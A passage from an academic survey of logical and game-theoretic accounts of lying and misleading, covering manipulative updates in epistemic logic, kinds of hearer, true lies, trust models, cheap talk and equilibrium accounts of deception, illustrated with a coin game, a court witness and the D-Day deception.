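Two of the four possible pairs remain. World 0 is paired with the lie, because *a* believes *p* there, and world 1 is paired with the honest statement, because *p* is false there. The lie cannot be paired with world 1, where *a* does not believe *p*, and the honest statement cannot be paired with world 0, where *p* is true.

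The actual world is now world 0 with the lie. Agent *a*'s only arrow from it leads back to it, so she still believes *p*. Before the testimony, *b* and *c* each had arrows from world 0 to both worlds. But for each of them the only arrow from the lie leads to the honest statement, so in the new model each has a single arrow from the actual world, to world 1 with the honest statement. In that world *p* is false and *a* believes that it is false. So *b* and *c* now believe that the accused was at home and that *a* believes it too. Agent *a* knows that she has fooled them, because they hold these beliefs in the only world she considers possible.

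In this framework, the lie gives *b* a false belief about *p* only if he takes it for an honest statement, meaning that his only arrow from the lie leads to the honest statement. If he is suspicious and considers both a lie and an honest statement possible, he also keeps an arrow from the actual world to itself, so he still considers it possible that *p* is true and possible that it is false, as he did before.

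### One update for true and false announcements

The public often cannot tell whether an announcement is true, so van Ditmarsch and colleagues define a single operation that covers both cases. They call it a manipulative update and write it ‡φ, where φ stands for any statement. It combines the ordinary truthful announcement !φ, which can take place only if φ is true and informs the hearers, with the lie ¡φ, which can take place only if φ is false and misleads them. In both cases, the hearers think the announcement is true.

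An easier way to get the same result is to keep all the worlds and delete every arrow that leads to a world where φ is false. The logicians Gerbrandy and Groeneveld proposed this operation in 1997. Suppose *p* is false, and a hearer who does not know whether *p* is true is told that it is. Deleting worlds would remove the world he is in, but deleting arrows leaves him there with a single arrow to a world where *p* is true, so he now falsely believes *p*. Logicians still work with both operations, and *Classification of σ-validity in iterated announcements* (2026) compares them.

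The speaker does not appear in this update. She is an outside observer whose beliefs are always correct, so the authors can replace the condition that she believes φ to be false with the condition that φ is false. Under this logic, honest mistakes are therefore lies, and Pablo's accidentally true statement about the cemetery is a truthful announcement. This would be a serious defect in a definition of lying, but it matters less for an account of misleading, because honest mistakes, such as the newspapers' reports about "Voltswagen", can mislead people as much as lies.

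Van Ditmarsch points out that we cannot represent agent *a*'s lie that *p* as an outsider's false announcement that *a* believes *p*, because *a* would then be part of the audience. She knows that *p* is false, so the update would delete her only arrow and leave her with inconsistent beliefs. He therefore developed a separate logic for agents who lie to each other.

### What a hearer believes after a lie

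The key axiom gives the hearer's beliefs after a lie. Write *B*ψ for "the hearer believes ψ", and read the square brackets as "after". Then

[¡φ]*B*ψ ↔ (¬φ → *B*[!φ]ψ).

When φ is false, the hearer believes ψ after the lie that φ if and only if she already believed that ψ would hold after a true announcement of φ. The condition that φ is false is needed only because announcing φ would not otherwise be a lie.

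Suppose a juror believes that the accused is innocent if he was at home. If a witness lies and says he was at home, the juror will conclude that he is innocent, although the witness never said so. She draws the same conclusions from the lie as she would from a truthful announcement.

The axiom for true announcements is the same except that its condition is φ instead of ¬φ. One of these conditions always holds, so for the combined update the authors can drop both:

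[‡φ]*B*ψ ↔ *B*[!φ]ψ.

The hearer's new beliefs therefore depend only on her earlier ones, and the facts determine only whether the new beliefs are correct. With similar axioms for "and" and "not", one can translate any claim about beliefs after an announcement into a claim about beliefs before it.

If φ is a plain fact such as *p*, a true announcement of *p* always leaves *p* true, so every hearer believes every lie about plain facts. This is an assumption of the update, so the logic shows what follows from believing a lie but doesn't explain why anyone would believe it.

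Lies about beliefs are more complicated, because accepting a statement can change whether it is true. Van Ditmarsch, Hendriks and Verbrugge (2020), in *Editors' Review and Introduction*, imagine telling somebody that Petra likes cheese and that he does not know it, when Petra does not like cheese. If he accepts this, he will believe that Petra likes cheese, so the lie will have misled him even though he will no longer believe the part about his not knowing.

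A lie can also become true because somebody accepts it. Suppose *p* is false, a hearer has no view about it, and a speaker tells her, "Either *p* is true or you believe that it is." The statement is false when the speaker makes it, but accepting it leads her to believe *p*, which makes the statement true. Logicians call this a "true lie". The hearer now accepts a true statement but is wrong about *p*. Checking whether she believes the announced sentence afterwards, or whether it is then true, is therefore not enough to establish whether the announcement misled her.

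### Hearers who already believed the opposite

The manipulative update has an odd effect on a hearer who already believes that φ is false. All of her arrows lead to worlds where φ is false, and the update deletes exactly those arrows, so she has none left. She believes whatever is true in every world that her arrows lead to, and if there are no such worlds, every claim passes this test. She therefore believes φ, its opposite and everything else. If she had considered even one world possible in which φ was true, her arrow to it would have survived and her beliefs would have stayed consistent. This gives the theorem

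[‡φ]*B*⊥ ↔ *B*¬φ,

where ⊥ is a contradiction. A hearer's beliefs become inconsistent if and only if she already believed the opposite of the announcement.

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues think this theorem vindicates Hannah Arendt, who wrote in 1967 that consistent lying destroys "the sense by which we take our bearings in the real world". The comparison is strained, because Arendt was describing cynics who refuse to believe anything, while the hearer in the theorem believes everything. The theorem also covers true announcements as well as lies. If a reader still believed in "Voltswagen" when the company admitted to the joke, the admission would make her beliefs inconsistent too.

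Real hearers do not behave like this. The reporters at the Palestine Hotel believed the opposite of what al-Sahhaf told them, but they did not end up believing everything. A more realistic logic could let hearers reject statements that contradict their beliefs, or revise those beliefs. Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch (2026), in *The Dynamic Turn in Paraconsistency*, change the underlying logic instead, so that a hearer can hold contradictory beliefs for a while without believing everything, and resolve the contradiction later.

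### A test for misleading

The test for misleading uses two standard kinds of model, S5 and KD45. In an S5 model, each agent's arrows divide the worlds into groups, and every world has arrows to all the worlds in its group, including itself. The actual world is therefore always among those the agent considers possible, so everything she believes is true. Logicians use S5 to model knowledge.

The logical account uses KD45 to model belief. In a KD45 model, every agent has at least one arrow from each world, which keeps her beliefs consistent, and she is never mistaken about which beliefs she has. But her arrows need not lead to the actual world, so she can be wrong about other things.

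Before the witness testifies, the model is S5. The hearers do not know where the accused was, but they have no false beliefs. After her lie, neither *b* nor *c* has an arrow to the actual world, so the model is KD45 and no longer S5. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues treat this change as the mark of genuine misleading. Deleting worlds from an S5 model always leaves an S5 model, which is why, as van Ditmarsch explains, an operation that only deletes worlds cannot represent a lie. (If a hearer already believed the opposite of the lie, the result is not even KD45, because she has no arrows left.)

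The test detects false beliefs whatever their cause, so it also works when nobody lies. In one example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent secretly learns that *p* is true. The others suspect nothing, so they wrongly believe she knows no more than before. The model is no longer S5, although nobody has said anything false.

The test needs to cover only the worlds that can be reached from the actual world by following the agents' arrows. Modelling a true announcement by deleting arrows leaves the worlds where it is false in the model, but without arrows to themselves, so the model as a whole is not S5. This doesn't affect the test, because no arrow leads to those worlds from the actual one.

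A more serious limitation is that the test works only if the hearers start with no false beliefs. If *b* is already wrong about the weather, the model is not S5 even before the witness speaks, and her lie turns one KD45 model into another. The lie still misleads *b* just as badly, but the test does not detect it.

### The verdict on the coin game

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues apply the test to the coin game using DEMO, a program that computes the new models and checks what is true in them. They cover all six ways a round can go. If the coin shows tails and *a* announces "heads", then in their model *b* still considers both sides possible and knows that he does not know which is up. They use DEMO to confirm that the model is still S5 after each possible announcement.

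They conclude that *a* lies by Augustine's definition, since she says what she believes to be false and intends *b* to believe it, but that she never dupes him. Elsewhere, though, they write that in a sense "no real lying takes place here at all". Their conclusion that nobody is misled does not depend on whether *a*'s statement counts as a lie.

They explain the difference between the game and public life with two conventions. In public life, people usually assume that everyone follows the rule "only speak the truth", so when somebody breaks it, the others believe her and she misleads them. In the game, the rule is "say anything in order to improve your payoff". The players all know this, so they do not believe each other's lies.

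This explanation fits the Volkswagen case. The reporters assumed the company was following the rule of truthfulness, and its release misled them. The explanation fits the case of the student and the dean less well. The dean expects students to follow the rule, and the student breaks it, but he does not mislead the dean, who has conclusive evidence. So breaking the rule misleads only hearers who think the speaker is following it and have no better evidence of their own.

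The rule of the game also does not guarantee disbelief. If two friends are trying to find each other in a crowd and each says whatever improves their own payoff, they should believe each other, because neither could gain by lying. Even in the coin game, *b* should believe *a* when she surrenders by announcing "tails". Yet in the paper's model he is as ignorant after "tails" as he was before. To know what to believe, he needs to know which announcement pays *a* best on each side of the coin, and the model of his beliefs leaves this out.

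### Where the verdict comes from

The paper represents an announcement in the game purely as a movement of money, rather than as a manipulative update, because *b* knows that *a* may be bluffing. If *a* announces "heads", a euro moves from her purse to the stakes, and *b*'s arrows stay as they were. The model was S5 before the announcement, so it is still S5 afterwards.

The program would have given the same answer if *a* never lied and *b* had every reason to believe her. With the manipulative update, it would have shown every bluff giving *b* a false belief. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues acknowledged this choice in a 2010 draft of the chapter, where they wrote that lying in games causes no false beliefs because the messages are not "deceptive or manipulative in our technical sense". But this means they assumed that nobody is duped, and the program's output provides no evidence for that assumption.

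A better argument for the same verdict uses the kind of event model that worked for the witness. Suppose that when *b* hears "heads", he considers two events possible: an honest announcement, which requires the coin to show heads, and a bluff, which requires tails. He cannot tell which is taking place, so he still considers both sides of the coin possible. Since *a* never announces "tails" when the coin shows heads, that announcement can only be honest, and *b* learns from it that the coin shows tails. The model stays S5 in every case, and this time the result follows from what *b* knows about how *a* plays.

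This is an instance of a general theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If every agent has an arrow from each world to itself and from each event to itself, then every agent also has an arrow from each world to itself in the combined model. A hearer with no false beliefs therefore cannot get one from a statement as long as she considers what is actually happening possible. If the speaker is lying, she only has to allow that the statement might be a lie.

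The logicians are therefore right about *b*'s outright beliefs, but their model is wrong about his credences. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues write that the players consider the opposite of what they hear "equally likely", which would mean a credence of 1/2. In equilibrium, *b*'s credence in heads after hearing "heads" is actually 3/4.

The authors concede this in their conclusion. They write that a rational *b* would form a belief about how probable the announcement is, so their logical analysis is "still too crude", and they suggest adding probabilities to it. Without probabilities, *b*'s arrows are the same whether *a* bluffs on one in three tails or one in a thousand.

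## Hearers who believe everything, reject contradictions or revise their beliefs

Under the manipulative update, every hearer believes every lie about a plain fact, and a hearer who already believed the opposite ends up believing everything. In *Dynamics of Lying* (2014), the journal version of his *Tale of Wonders*, van Ditmarsch describes two other kinds of hearer who handle such contradictions better. He also models the speaker as an agent who can be unsure or wrong.

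### A speaker with beliefs of her own

A speaker outside the model is always right about the facts, so she can only tell the truth or lie. Van Ditmarsch compares her to a god or a devil. He points out that the devil can lie but cannot bluff, by which he means asserting something without knowing whether it is true. A speaker who is one of the agents can also bluff or make honest mistakes.

All these statements change the arrows in the same way. The speaker keeps hers, because her own words tell her nothing new. Each hearer deletes his arrows to worlds in which the speaker does not believe what she said. For lies, this gives the axiom

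[¡ᵃφ]*B*ᵇψ ↔ (*B*ᵃ¬φ → *B*ᵇ[!ᵃφ]ψ),

where the raised letters show whose statement or belief it is. It differs from the earlier axiom for lies in that *a* must believe φ to be false, whether or not it is. The matching axiom for *a*'s own beliefs has a lie on both sides, so she does not fool herself.

This version separates two steps that the version with an outside speaker combines. The hearer concludes that the speaker believes what she said, but he accepts the statement only if he thinks she is right about it. A juror who suspects that a witness has mixed up her dates can take her lie for an honest statement and still have no view about where the accused was, so the lie misleads him only about what she believes.

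### The same lie told to three jurors

Suppose the witness from the last section testifies again. She knows the accused was out but says he was at home. Three jurors hear her, and all assume she knows where he was.

The first juror is credulous and reacts just as a hearer does under the manipulative update.

The second juror, a sceptic, accepts the testimony only if it is compatible with what he already believes. If he had no opinion, the witness fools him as easily as she fools the credulous juror. If he believed that the accused was out, he rejects her testimony and concludes that she is lying, since he assumes that she knows the truth. Van Ditmarsch also considers sceptics who are less sure what the speaker knows, and writes that a charitable one will attribute the false statement to an honest mistake, which would itself be a false belief if she was lying. In his formal model, however,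 such a hearer does not decide whether the statement was a lie, a guess or a mistake.

The third juror revises his beliefs. He ranks the worlds he cannot rule out by how plausible they are, and he believes whatever is true in the most plausible ones. He *knows* only what is true in all the worlds he cannot rule out. A statement reorders these worlds without deleting any. Those in which the speaker is honest move to the top, those in which she is guessing come next, and those in which she is lying come last. His earlier ranking only determines the order within each group. He therefore believes the witness even if he already thought that the accused was out. She fails to convince him only if he has conclusive evidence that rules out every world in which she is telling the truth, for example because he was with the accused that evening.

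| Juror | Had no opinion | Believed that the accused was out | The lie gives him a false belief if |
|---|---|---|---|
| credulous | believes "at home" | believes everything, including "at home" | he hears it |
| sceptical | believes "at home" | still believes "out" | it fits what he believes |
| revising | believes "at home" | switches to "at home" | he cannot rule it out |

In *The Invention of Lying*, the hero at one point announces a fact, then its negation, then the fact again, and his listeners believe him every time. Only revising hearers could do this. Credulous ones would believe everything after the second announcement, and sceptical ones would stay with the first. (The same listeners also believe him when he says he has one arm, while he gestures with both hands. Even a revising hearer should reject that.)

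The sceptical juror does best in the table, but only because his earlier belief happened to be true. A sceptical hearer of this kind keeps his first belief whether or not it is true, while a revising hearer favours what he heard most recently. For example, a sceptical reader who believes the news about "Voltswagen" will reject the company's later admission that it was joking, because the admission contradicts his belief, whereas a revising reader will accept the correction.

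A hearer who rejects a public statement can still learn from it, because he can consider how it affected what other people believe. The reporters on the hotel balconies did not believe al-Sahhaf, but they had reason to think that people who could not see the palace might now believe him.

### The consecutive-numbers riddle

Van Ditmarsch tests his logic on an old riddle. Anne and Bill each hear a whispered natural number (0 is allowed), and both know that the two numbers differ by one. Anne has 2, so she thinks Bill has 1 or 3. Bill has 3, so he thinks Anne has 2 or 4. With Anne's number first, the relevant pairs are (0,1), (2,1), (2,3), (4,3) and so on.

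If Anne and Bill are honest, they can work out each other's numbers just by saying whether they know them. Anne says she does not know Bill's number. That rules out (0,1), because if she had 0 she would know that he has 1. Bill says he does not know hers either. That rules out (2,1), because if he had 1 he would now know that she has 2. Anne now knows that he has 3, and she says she knows his number. Bill infers that she has 2, since with 4 she would still be unsure.

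Suppose that Anne opens with the lie "I know your number." This could be true only if she had 0, but Bill has 3 and is certain that she has 2 or 4. She could not know his number in either case, so he cannot believe her. Anne could not foresee this because, for all she knew, Bill had 1, and then he would have believed her and wrongly concluded that she had 0.

A credulous Bill would believe everything. A sceptical Bill rejects Anne's statement and still does not know whether she has 2 or 4. A revising Bill does the same, because the rules of the riddle give him conclusive evidence against her. Van Ditmarsch notes that Bill could informally infer that Anne probably has 2, since if she had 4, she would have known that her lie could not succeed. This conclusion does not follow in the logic, which does not represent what she hoped to achieve.

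In the other version, Anne honestly says that she does not know Bill's number, and Bill then falsely says that he knows hers. Anne thinks that he has 1 or 3. He would know her number by now only if he had 1, so she concludes that he has 1. All three kinds of hearer would make this mistake, because Bill's lie is consistent with what Anne believes.

Anne then says, "I know your number." She is sincere but wrong, and Bill can work out her number from her mistake. If she had 4, she would have thought that he had 3 or 5. He could not have known her number with either, so she would have seen through his lie. She must therefore have 2. Bill now knows her number, so what he said as a lie has become true. Anne is right that Bill knows her number, but she still thinks that his is 1.

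### Lies that become true

Bill's lie became true because Anne replied to it, whereas the "true lie" in the last section became true as soon as the hearer accepted it. *True Lies* (Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang, 2018) sorts announcements by whether they are true before and after the announcement. In this table's examples, the hearer has no idea whether it is raining.

| | True afterwards | False afterwards |
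|---|---|---|
| True when announced | "It is raining" | "It is raining and you don't believe it" |
| False when announced | "It is raining or you believe that it is" | "It is raining" |

The sentence at the top right is based on an example from the philosopher G. E. Moore, who in 1942 discussed how odd it is to say that you went to the cinema last Tuesday but don't believe that you did.

A lie can become true by making a credulous hearer's beliefs inconsistent. Suppose a liar tells her "You believe that it is raining" when she does not. She knows her own beliefs, so the statement contradicts them. She then believes everything, including that it is raining, which makes the statement true. Ågotnes and colleagues are more interested in true lies that the hearer considers possible beforehand, because these leave her beliefs consistent. For a single hearer, they give an exact test, based on a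 sentence's logical form, of whether the sentence always becomes true when told as such a lie. Nobody had such a test for several hearers. They also prove that if hearers need not know their own beliefs, only trivial sentences that are never false are guaranteed to become true in this way.

The true lie in the last section left its hearer wrong about a plain fact. The same happens whenever a single hearer knows what she believes and accepts a false statement that she considered possible. She cannot be wrong about the part that concerns her own beliefs, so the statement must be false because of some plain fact. She now accepts the statement's claim about that fact, and the claim is still false because accepting it does not change the fact.

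A lie that has become true may become false again if the speaker repeats it. Ågotnes and colleagues conjectured which patterns of true and false a sentence can be guaranteed to follow when the speaker repeats it. Yamada (2026), in *Classification of σ-validity in iterated announcements*, disproved the conjecture and worked out which patterns can in fact be guaranteed. A sentence that always stays true after a true announcement stays true however often the speaker repeats it. True lies are less stable, since for any number *k*, Yamada constructs a sentence that becomes true when announced and is sure to stay true through *k* announcements, but may turn false at the next.

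Lies can also come true because people act on them. Ågotnes and colleagues adapt a Chinese folktale in which Yingtai and Shanbo are secretly in love. Each will go to a party only if the other is going, and neither plans to go. Their friend Mei privately tells each of them that the other is coming. Both then go, so both lies come true. Pablo's lie about the cemetery, by contrast, was true by accident before he told it. Mei's lies leave Yingtai and Shanbo with true beliefs about who is coming, but each wrongly believes that their own arrival will surprise the other.

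### Trust and a record of past lies

Van Ditmarsch's hearers compare a statement with what they already believe and ignore who is speaking, so a notorious liar can fool them as easily as anyone else can. He defends belief as the default, arguing that lies are the exception and that checking for them takes a lot of effort. But he acknowledges that his hearers do not become more confident when several people tell them the same thing, and that they keep no count of past lies. Icard and colleagues leave trust out of their model of *The Wall* and stipulate which statements the interrogators would find credible.

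One way to add trust is to limit it by subject. In *Belief Revision and Trust* (2014), the hearer judges which situations a speaker can tell apart, and treats a report of one situation as equally good evidence for any other the speaker cannot tell from it. A patient thus ignores a doctor's report about jewellery, and if the doctor makes a single statement about both an illness and a necklace, the patient accepts only the medical part. This works well for differences in expertise, but is less useful when a doctor who knows about illnesses has a reason to lie about them.

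In *Dynamic Logic of Trust-Based Beliefs*, Jiang, Naumov and Zhang (2025) make belief depend explicitly on which sources the hearer trusts. Their example is a tweet that hackers sent from the Associated Press's account on 23 April 2013, reporting that there had been two explosions in the White House and that Barack Obama was injured. Two minutes later the S&P 500 had fallen by 0.95%, or $136.5 billion. One trader blamed the fall on algorithms that follow the news.

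Their model has three worlds. In the first, the White House is safe and the tweet is about a wedding. In the second, the actual one, the White House is safe and the tweet reports explosions. In the third, the tweet reports explosions that really happened. Reading the tweet rules out the first world for everyone. A reader who trusts the agency also sets aside worlds in which its tweet is unreliable, so only the third remains and she believes the explosions happened. A reader who does not trust it still considers the second and third worlds possible, so the tweet does not mislead her. If a reader's trusted sources together rule out every world, she has to trust fewer of them, but Jiang and colleagues do not say how she should choose. They also describe an earlier logic in which an agent's beliefs determine whom she trusts, rather than the reverse.

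A hearer who can check a claim may not need to decide in advance whether to believe it. Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch were inspired by Coup, a card game in which players may lie about their cards and others may challenge them. In one of their examples, Cath tells Anne and Bill that she does not hold clubs, then tells Bill privately that this statement was unreliable and that she does hold clubs. Bill can keep both statements in mind without believing everything. He challenges her, she shows a spade, and he learns that her first statement was true.

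Keeping a record of past lies takes numbers, and recent models that do so are not logics in van Ditmarsch's sense. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) gives the speaker a trust score *r* between 0 and 1, the hearer's estimate of how often she admits bad news when there is some. The score changes by the rule

new *r* = (1 − ρ)*r* + ρλ,

where λ is 1 after an honest admission and 0 after a lie that the hearer detects. The number ρ sets how much recent conduct counts. With ρ = 0.1, a score of 0.8 rises to 0.82 after an admission and falls to 0.72 after a detected lie. Undetected lies leave it unchanged.

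That last feature makes liars seem more honest than they are, as the coin game shows. In 18 equilibrium rounds, *a* admits to tails six times and lies three times, and *b* catches two of the lies. A score that follows the rule will stay near 6/8, or 3/4, although she is honest on only 2/3 of tails. If *b* relied on that score, his credence in heads after hearing "heads" would be 4/5 instead of the correct 3/4.

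The agents in *Mass Manipulation in Simulated Social Networks* (2026) have more evidence for judging messages. They weigh each message by their running estimate of the speaker's honesty, by how surprising the message is, and by a telltale sign, like a blush, that accompanies one lie in ten. But they also send each other messages about who is honest, so a liar can overstate her own honesty or that of agents likely to speak well of her.

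*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) considers a hearer who is told how a source behaves but is not sure that the description is right. If she trusts the description completely, how far a message moves her beliefs should depend only on the ratio between its probabilities in different situations. A message that the source would send 80% of the time if a claim is true and 40% if it is false should move her as much as one with probabilities of 8% and 4%. A less trusting hearer may react differently to the rarer message, since receiving something so unlikely is a reason to doubt the description. The paper cites a finding by Saeed (2026) that making a message rarer without changing the ratio changes people's average beliefs, so at least some of them do not update as complete trust requires.

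These hearers judge a speaker by her record or by how odd her messages are. In the coin game, *b* needs neither, because he can use *a*'s payoffs to work out how often she should lie.

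## The equilibrium account: misleading requires a wrong picture of the speaker

Game theorists usually assume that every hearer understands the speaker's strategy as well as *b* understands *a*'s in the coin game. In equilibrium, the hearer knows how likely the speaker is to send each message in each situation. He cannot tell whether a particular statement is true, but he knows how strong it is as evidence. On this view, a falsehood misleads him only if he is wrong about the speaker's strategy.

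Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) take this view in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*. They define deception as using communication to induce false beliefs and exploiting them to one's own advantage, and they call such beliefs "clearly incompatible with traditional equilibrium analysis". They do not count bluffing in poker as deception, because the bluffer exploits a belief that is imprecise but not incorrect.

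The coin game shows what they have in mind. In equilibrium, *b* hears "heads" in two thirds of rounds, and his credence in heads rises to 3/4. In the other third he hears "tails", and it falls to 0. His average credence after the announcement is therefore

2/3 · 3/4 + 1/3 · 0 = 1/2,

the same as before it. This holds in any game where the hearer applies Bayes' rule to the speaker's true strategy. If some messages raise his credence, others must lower it by enough to compensate. However often she lies, she cannot make him too optimistic on average. A hearer who *is* too optimistic on average must have misjudged how she behaves.

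### All claims false, all beliefs right

Suppose job applicants report their own test scores. Every applicant adds 2 to her score, and every employer knows this and subtracts 2. An applicant who scored 31 claims 33, and the employer concludes that she scored 31. Every claim is a lie by Sobel's definition, but every employer forms a true belief. If an honest newcomer with a score of 31 reports it accurately, employers will think she scored 29. Her true statement misleads them because they are wrong about her strategy.

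Whether this arrangement is an equilibrium depends on what the applicants want. If they want employers to know their real scores, perhaps because they would be miserable in a job that is too hard for them, nobody has a reason to change. But most applicants would like to look better than they are. An applicant who added 3 instead of 2 would get credit for an extra point, so the others would follow, employers would start subtracting 3, and the exaggeration would keep growing. Predictable exaggeration is therefore harmless, but when applicants want to look better than they are, it stays at 2 only if something else stops it from growing.

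### Why the choice of words makes no difference

Economists call messages cheap talk if they bind nobody and affect the players' payoffs only through what the hearer infers from them and then does.

A guide knows whether the safe path is on the left or the right, and a hiker does not. Both want him to arrive safely. In one equilibrium, she tells the truth and he follows her directions. In another, she always lies, saying the dangerous path is the safe one, and he always takes the other path. He arrives safely in both equilibria, and neither of them could do better by changing only their own strategy.

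Sobel proves a general version of this. If we swap the messages in any equilibrium of a cheap-talk game one-to-one, and the hearer responds to each new message as he did to the one it replaces, the result is another equilibrium with the same outcomes. If the hearer's response ever varies in the original equilibrium, we can choose the swap so that the speaker lies. An informative equilibrium can therefore consist of lies.

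This is a serious limitation in explaining why people lie. A shared language does not determine which of the two equilibria the guide and the hiker will play. As Sobel points out, they also have to expect each other to use the words in the ordinary way, and then do so. Two strangers on a mountain would almost certainly take "left" to mean left, but the theory only permits this and does not explain it.

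Cheap-talk games also always have what economists call a babbling equilibrium, in which the hearer ignores every message. If the hiker ignores the guide, she gains nothing by naming the safe path, and if she says "left" every time, he is right to ignore her. Her statement is false whenever the safe path is on the right, but it never misleads him. Both would prefer the informative equilibrium, but neither can reach it by changing only their own strategy.

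The announcements in the coin game are not cheap talk, because saying "heads" costs *a* a second euro and saying "tails" gives up the pot. Swapping the words would change who pays. This is why *b* can learn something from *a* even though her gains are his losses. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational?*, explains why *b* could learn nothing from *a* if the announcements were cheap talk. Any information that helped him would hurt her, so she would do better to make her message uninformative, and he should ignore it.

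### How conflicting interests limit what a speaker can convey

Most speakers and hearers have interests that partly conflict. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) is the classic analysis of such cases. It shows that if the speaker always wants the hearer to choose something higher than he would choose himself, she cannot convey everything she knows by cheap talk. In every equilibrium she divides the possible situations into intervals and tells him only which interval contains the actual one.

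Suppose an analyst knows the quality of a share, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. An investor wants to match his investment to the quality, so he would invest 40 in a share of quality 40. The analyst wants him to invest 10 more than the quality. Each loses the square of the difference between the actual investment and the one they want.

If the investor believed exact figures, the analyst would add 10 to them. If he subtracted 10, she would add 20. But she can credibly tell him whether the share is "poor" or "good". Let *c* be the quality at which she switches from one word to the other. The investor responds to "poor" with the average quality of poor shares, *c*/2, and to "good" with (*c* + 100)/2. At the switching point she must be indifferent between these responses, so the investment she wants, *c* + 10, has to lie halfway between them:

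*c* + 10 = *c*/2 + 25, so *c* = 30.

She calls shares with quality below 30 poor and the rest good. He invests 15 if she says "poor" and 65 if she says "good". If the share's quality is exactly 30, she wants him to invest 40, which is 25 away from both amounts.

If she wants him to invest *b* more than he would like, the switching point is 50 − 2*b*. It falls to 0 when *b* reaches 25. From then on, only babbling is possible, where the investor ignores her and invests 50. If *b* is less than 8⅓, she can credibly use three grades. In general, she can convey more as their interests get closer.

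The analyst need not lie, because "poor" and "good" can be true descriptions of the two intervals, but her bias still hurts them both. If she always revealed the exact quality, the investor would lose nothing and she would lose 10² = 100. With two grades, he loses about 308 on average and she loses about 408. She would gain if she could commit in advance to revealing the exact quality, but once she has seen a particular share, she wants to push the investor's estimate of it upwards, and he knows this.

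### Hearers who take claims at face value

Kartik and colleagues bring back false beliefs by allowing some hearers to be credulous. Suppose a quarter of employers believe whatever score an applicant claims, and the rest know how much applicants exaggerate. Each applicant makes the same claim to every employer and wants the employers' average estimate to be half a point above her real score.

If she adds 2, the credulous employers overestimate her by 2 and the others get her score right. The average error is 1/4 · 2 = 1/2, which is what she wants, so she has no reason to claim more. In general, if she wants the average estimate to be *b* points too high and a share *s* of the employers are credulous, she exaggerates by *b*/*s*. If only one employer in twenty is credulous, she adds 10 points, so credulous employers overestimate her by more when there are fewer of them.

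The applicant gains less if she is writing to a single employer with a one-in-four chance of being credulous. Kartik and colleagues find an equilibrium in which she again exaggerates by 2 points, but she cannot average over many readers. A credulous employer overestimates her by 2, which is 1.5 more than she wants, and a sophisticated one does not overestimate her at all, which is 0.5 less than she wants. With squared losses, she loses 3/4 · 0.5² + 1/4 · 1.5² = 0.75 on average. If all applicants were honest and every employer knew it, she would lose only 0.25. She still exaggerates because a sophisticated employer would subtract 2 points even if she were honest.

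The applicant exaggerates even if the employer is not credulous, as long as she thinks he might be. She adds 2 points, he subtracts them, and the only false belief is the applicant's belief about the employer.

Exaggeration can also stop growing because lying is unpleasant or risky. In another example, Kartik and colleagues assume that all hearers are sophisticated but that lying lowers the speaker's payoff by *k* times the square of the exaggeration. The exaggeration is 0 for an applicant with the lowest possible score and approaches *b*/*k* as scores rise. With *b* = 1/2 and *k* = 1/4, high scorers overstate by almost 2 points, and nobody is wrong about them. The penalty for lying makes the earlier example nearly stable even though applicants want to look better than they are.

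These results assume that the test has no maximum score. If the maximum is 50 and nobody can claim more, the best applicants run out of room to exaggerate, so several of them will make the same claim and even a sophisticated employer cannot tell them apart.

The model fits some real advice fairly well. Henry Blodget, an analyst at Merrill Lynch during the dot-com bubble, rated shares on a scale from 1 (buy) to 5 (sell). Between 1999 and 2001 he gave no internet share a 4 or a 5, according to the regulator's case against him, which Crawford retells. Shares in one company, LifeMinders, fell from $22.69 to between $3 and $5, but Blodget kept rating them 2 for the short run and 1 for the long run while privately telling colleagues how bad he thought they were. An investor who knew that he never gave low ratings could have treated a 2 as a weak recommendation, but one who took the scale literally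 had no reason to sell.

Kartik and colleagues use their model to argue for rules that separate a bank's research from its investment banking. If every investor were sophisticated, biased research would only make the bank's advice less informative, and the bank should want the separation without being forced. When some investors are credulous, the bank can profit from misleading them, so it may need to be forced to separate the two. Sophisticated investors lose nothing from such a rule, since they correct for the bias anyway.

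### Simple and sophisticated players on D-Day

Speakers can also mislead hearers about what they are going to do. Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, starts from the Allied invasion of France in 1944. The Allies placed a fake army in the Thames Estuary to suggest that they would land at Calais. The Germans concentrated too much of their defence there, and the Allies landed in Normandy. (Crawford admits that the real history was much more complex.)

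Ordinary equilibrium cannot explain why the Allies' pretence of heading for Calais worked, because the Germans should have ignored a message that an enemy could send with little effort. It also leaves unexplained why the Allies, if they expected to fool the Germans, did not pretend to be heading for Normandy and attack Calais, which was the better place to land if undefended.

Crawford answers that many players follow simple rules. Some defenders believe the message, and others assume the opposite. Simple attackers expect to meet one kind or the other. An attacker who expects a believer announces Normandy and attacks Calais, and one who expects a doubter announces Calais and attacks it. Crawford adds sophisticated players, who know how common each kind of player is and choose the best response to the mixture.

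If sophisticated players are common, the message conveys no information and the battle goes as it would have without it. If they are rare, sophisticated attackers send whatever message fools the most common kind of simple defender, and then attack Normandy. Suppose most simple defenders are believers, so the message is "Calais". A sophisticated defender who hears it will defend Calais too, because most attackers who send this message are simple and will attack there. He loses when he meets a sophisticated attacker, although he knew this might happen. Crawford says that such a defender may allow himself to be "deceived", and the quotation marks are Crawford's.

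The simple defenders fit the equilibrium account well, because the speaker misleads them by exploiting their mistake about her strategy. A true message can mislead in the same way. In the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, which Crawford also discusses, the general Kongming waits in ambush beside a bad road and lights campfires there. His fleeing enemy Cao Cao has read that a show of force signals weakness, so he decides the fires are a trick, takes the bad road and is caught.

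### Hearers who know only averages

Crawford's simple players have false beliefs about their opponents. In *A Theory of Deception*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2010) show that a speaker can mislead even a hearer whose information about her is correct but too coarse. He knows how she behaves on average over a group of situations, but not in each one. Economists call such a group an analogy class. *Analogy based expectation equilibrium and related concepts* (2026), a survey of these models, defines it as a set of contingencies, each specifying who is acting, what the players privately know and what has happened so far.

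*Towards a Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2005), an earlier version of the paper, gives an everyday example. Suppose that manipulative people slightly dislike looking others in the eye and avoid it when they have nothing to gain. Eye contact is then a sign of honesty on average. But when manipulators have something to gain, they all make eye contact, so you can infer nothing from it. If you know only the average, you will trust manipulators exactly when they have something to gain.

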